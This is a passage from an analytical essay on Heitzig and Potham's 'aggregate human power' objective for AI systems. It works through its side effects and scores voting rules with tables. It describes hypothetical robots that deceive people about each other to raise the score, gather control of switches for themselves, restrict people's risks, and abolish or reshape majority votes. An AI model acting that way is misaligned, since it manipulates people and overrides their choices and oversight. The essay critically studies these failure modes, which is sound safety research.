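- *Restricting risks.* Suppose somebody could have a pill that causes a permanent coma. In one worked example, the robot provides it only if the chance of their taking it is below about one in a million at each step. A care home robot might restrict ordinary risks for the same reason.
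- *Deceiving people about each other.* In a game for two people, correct expectations lead to one person reaching their goal for certain and the other one time in three. If the robot makes each of them wrongly expect the other to be uncooperative, both cooperate, and each succeeds three times in four. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the deception raises P by 1.5 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs about other people.
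- *Gaining power for itself.* A robot that opens boxes of switches passes on those with labels a person can read. If most of the labels are readable only by robots, it ends up controlling more switches than the person does.

Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that all of these effects are undesirable, since each occurs only when it raises aggregate human power. They still call for independent researchers to attack the whole approach and look for failures.

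There is little evidence so far that the objective works in practice. In a small simulated grid, a robot had to help a person behind a locked door without being told where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is encouraging, but the grid had only one person in it, so the experiment couldn't test the formula for balancing one person's power against another's.

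### Who writes the list of goals

The lamp panel that a robot maximizing empowerment would give Ruth is worthless here, because it doesn't help her reach any of the four places she might want to go. But a badly chosen list of goals can bring the problem back. Suppose the list contains the four places and sixteen kinds of tea. A tea machine then gives Ruth 4 bits, while a ride to whichever place she chooses gives her 2. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could exploit the choice of goals like this. They don't claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective on its own.

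Heitzig and Potham recognize that some goals come in many more variations than others. As an alternative, they suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so nobody has to list the goals. But people then get credit for states that would have occurred anyway. For example, with ζ = 2 and γ = 0.99, someone who can only watch a long, predetermined series of events scores 5.7 bits.

### Scores for the five test rules

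Heitzig and Potham's formula applies directly to voting rules, though they don't score any. We assume that each voter's possible goals are a yes and a no, and that everybody votes for the outcome they want where that helps. Averaging over the other voters' goals then treats their votes as fair coin tosses. The table uses ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and no discounting.

| Rule and voter | Chance of a yes if wanted | Chance of a no if wanted | Power (bits) | P for all three voters |
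|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decides: A | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2.17 |
| A decides: B or C | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 | −2.17 |
| Majority: each voter | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.17 | −1.42 |
| Unanimity: each voter | 1/4 | 1 | 0.09 | −1.50 |
| Odd-even: each voter | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 | −2.58 |
| Fixed outcome: each voter | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.58 |

Majority rule ranks first by P, and none of the 256 rules for three voters has a higher P. A dictatorship ranks fourth, because A's gain doesn't make up for the unpredictable outcomes that B and C face. The odd-even rule ranks last, even though it has the highest total pivotality. For a committee of three, an AI system that maximized P would choose sensibly.

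Some scores are negative because the calculation counts only final outcomes as goals. Heitzig and Potham do the same in their one-step examples, but their axioms also require at least one goal that the present situation already meets. Adding such a goal, for instance that the vote is still open, makes every individual score positive but does not change the ranking of the five rules.

### When a fixed outcome beats majority rule

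The result changes in a five-member committee under majority rule, where a member gets the outcome they want with probability 11/16, or 69 per cent. That is below the 71 per cent needed for a two-way choice to give a member positive power, so each member's power is −0.08 bits. If the AI system abolished the vote and fixed the outcome, it would raise each member's power to 0 bits, whichever outcome it chose.

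Unanimity would score slightly higher still, at 0.006 bits, because each member can guarantee a no. So an AI system that could redesign the committee would replace majority rule with a veto for every member. In a large group, this would make the outcome almost fixed, since hardly any proposal would pass.

Whether majority rule or a fixed outcome scores higher depends on ζ. If S is a member's chance of getting what they want under majority rule, the two rules tie when 2S^ζ = 1, and the table gives the value of ζ that solves this equation. Majority rule scores higher for smaller values of ζ and a fixed outcome for larger ones.

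| Voters | Chance of getting the outcome one wants | Power under majority rule, ζ = 2 (bits) | ζ at which a fixed outcome ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 0.17 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 69% | −0.08 | 1.85 |
| 31 | 57% | −0.61 | 1.24 |
| 101 | 54% | −0.78 | 1.12 |
| 1 million (approx.) | 50.04% | −1.00 | 1.001 |

As the electorate grows, a member's power approaches −1 bit, which is the score under the odd-even rule. For any ζ above 1, a fixed outcome scores higher than a majority vote once the electorate is large enough, and choosing a smaller ζ only raises the size at which this happens.

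With ζ = 1 the problem disappears. For a yes-or-no outcome, a person's two capabilities then add up to 1 plus their steering, the amount by which they can raise the chance of a yes. Their power is therefore log₂(1 + steering), which is zero under both the fixed outcome and the odd-even rule and positive under majority rule for any number of voters. But the reliability axiom rules out ζ = 1. Under that axiom, power depends on how predictable the outcome is as well as on steering, and in a large electorate each person's steering is too small to offset the uncertainty about the result.

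### Later votes, wider goals and groups

A defender can reply that real committees vote more than once. Suppose the five members vote twice, and each wants the visiting hours either extended at least once or left alone at least once. The measure averages over other people's goals separately at each step, so the votes are independent and each member has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Each member then has 0.70 bits, well above the figure for the fixed outcome.

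For the same reason, arrangements in which nobody has any influence also score well. If a coin decides the visiting hours ten times, each resident will almost certainly see the outcome they wanted at least once, so each has 0.997 bits. Ten meetings of the odd-even committee give the same score. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) separates power from getting what one wants, much as Brian Barry separated decisiveness from luck. Capability combines the two because it counts a goal as reached no matter who or what brought it about.

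In the first version, Heitzig and Potham required that no situation that meets a goal could lead to another that also meets it. This would rule out the goal "extended hours at some point" but allow "extended hours on 1 June". Repeated coin tosses would then bring no advantage, but neither would repeated votes, and the score for a five-member majority would fall back to −0.08.

Another reply is that people have many goals unrelated to any one ballot. Counting those goals makes the loss look smaller but doesn't remove it. Power over unrelated matters adds up, so a resident with 10 bits of power over other matters would have a total of 9.92 bits under majority rule and 10 under a fixed outcome. The AI system would still prefer the fixed outcome.

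Dropping the assumption that the other voters' goals are independent of one's own would help more. If each of the other four members wants the same outcome as Ruth with probability 0.6, she gets her way 82 per cent of the time and has 0.43 bits. But much of that increase comes from other people agreeing with her rather than from her own vote.

The most promising reply is to also score the *collective power* of groups, based on how well each group could reach goals its members share. Heitzig and Potham suggest this but don't develop it. In the committee of five, any three members can guarantee either outcome under majority rule, so they have 1 bit together. Two members who vote alike succeed seven times in eight, which gives them 0.61 bits. In the next table, the same formula for P combines the scores of all 31 possible groups, including single members.

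| Rule for five voters | P, single members only | P, all 31 groups |
|---|---|---|
| A decides | −3.09 | −5.25 |
| Majority | −2.40 | −4.31 |
| Unanimity | −2.32 | −4.84 |
| Odd-even | −3.32 | −5.92 |
| Fixed outcome | −2.32 | −4.95 |

When groups are included, majority rule ranks first again, and its advantage over a fixed outcome approaches one bit as the electorate grows. The odd-even rule still ranks last because no group smaller than the whole committee can control its outcome.

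The group version assumes that people who share a goal can find each other and coordinate, which is a strong assumption for thirty residents and an even stronger one for a million voters. Thirty residents also form about a billion groups, each of which adds a term to the score. The software could estimate the total from a random sample of groups, but only thirty of the terms are for single residents. Unless small groups counted for more, the score would barely change if one resident lost power over a matter that concerned only that resident.
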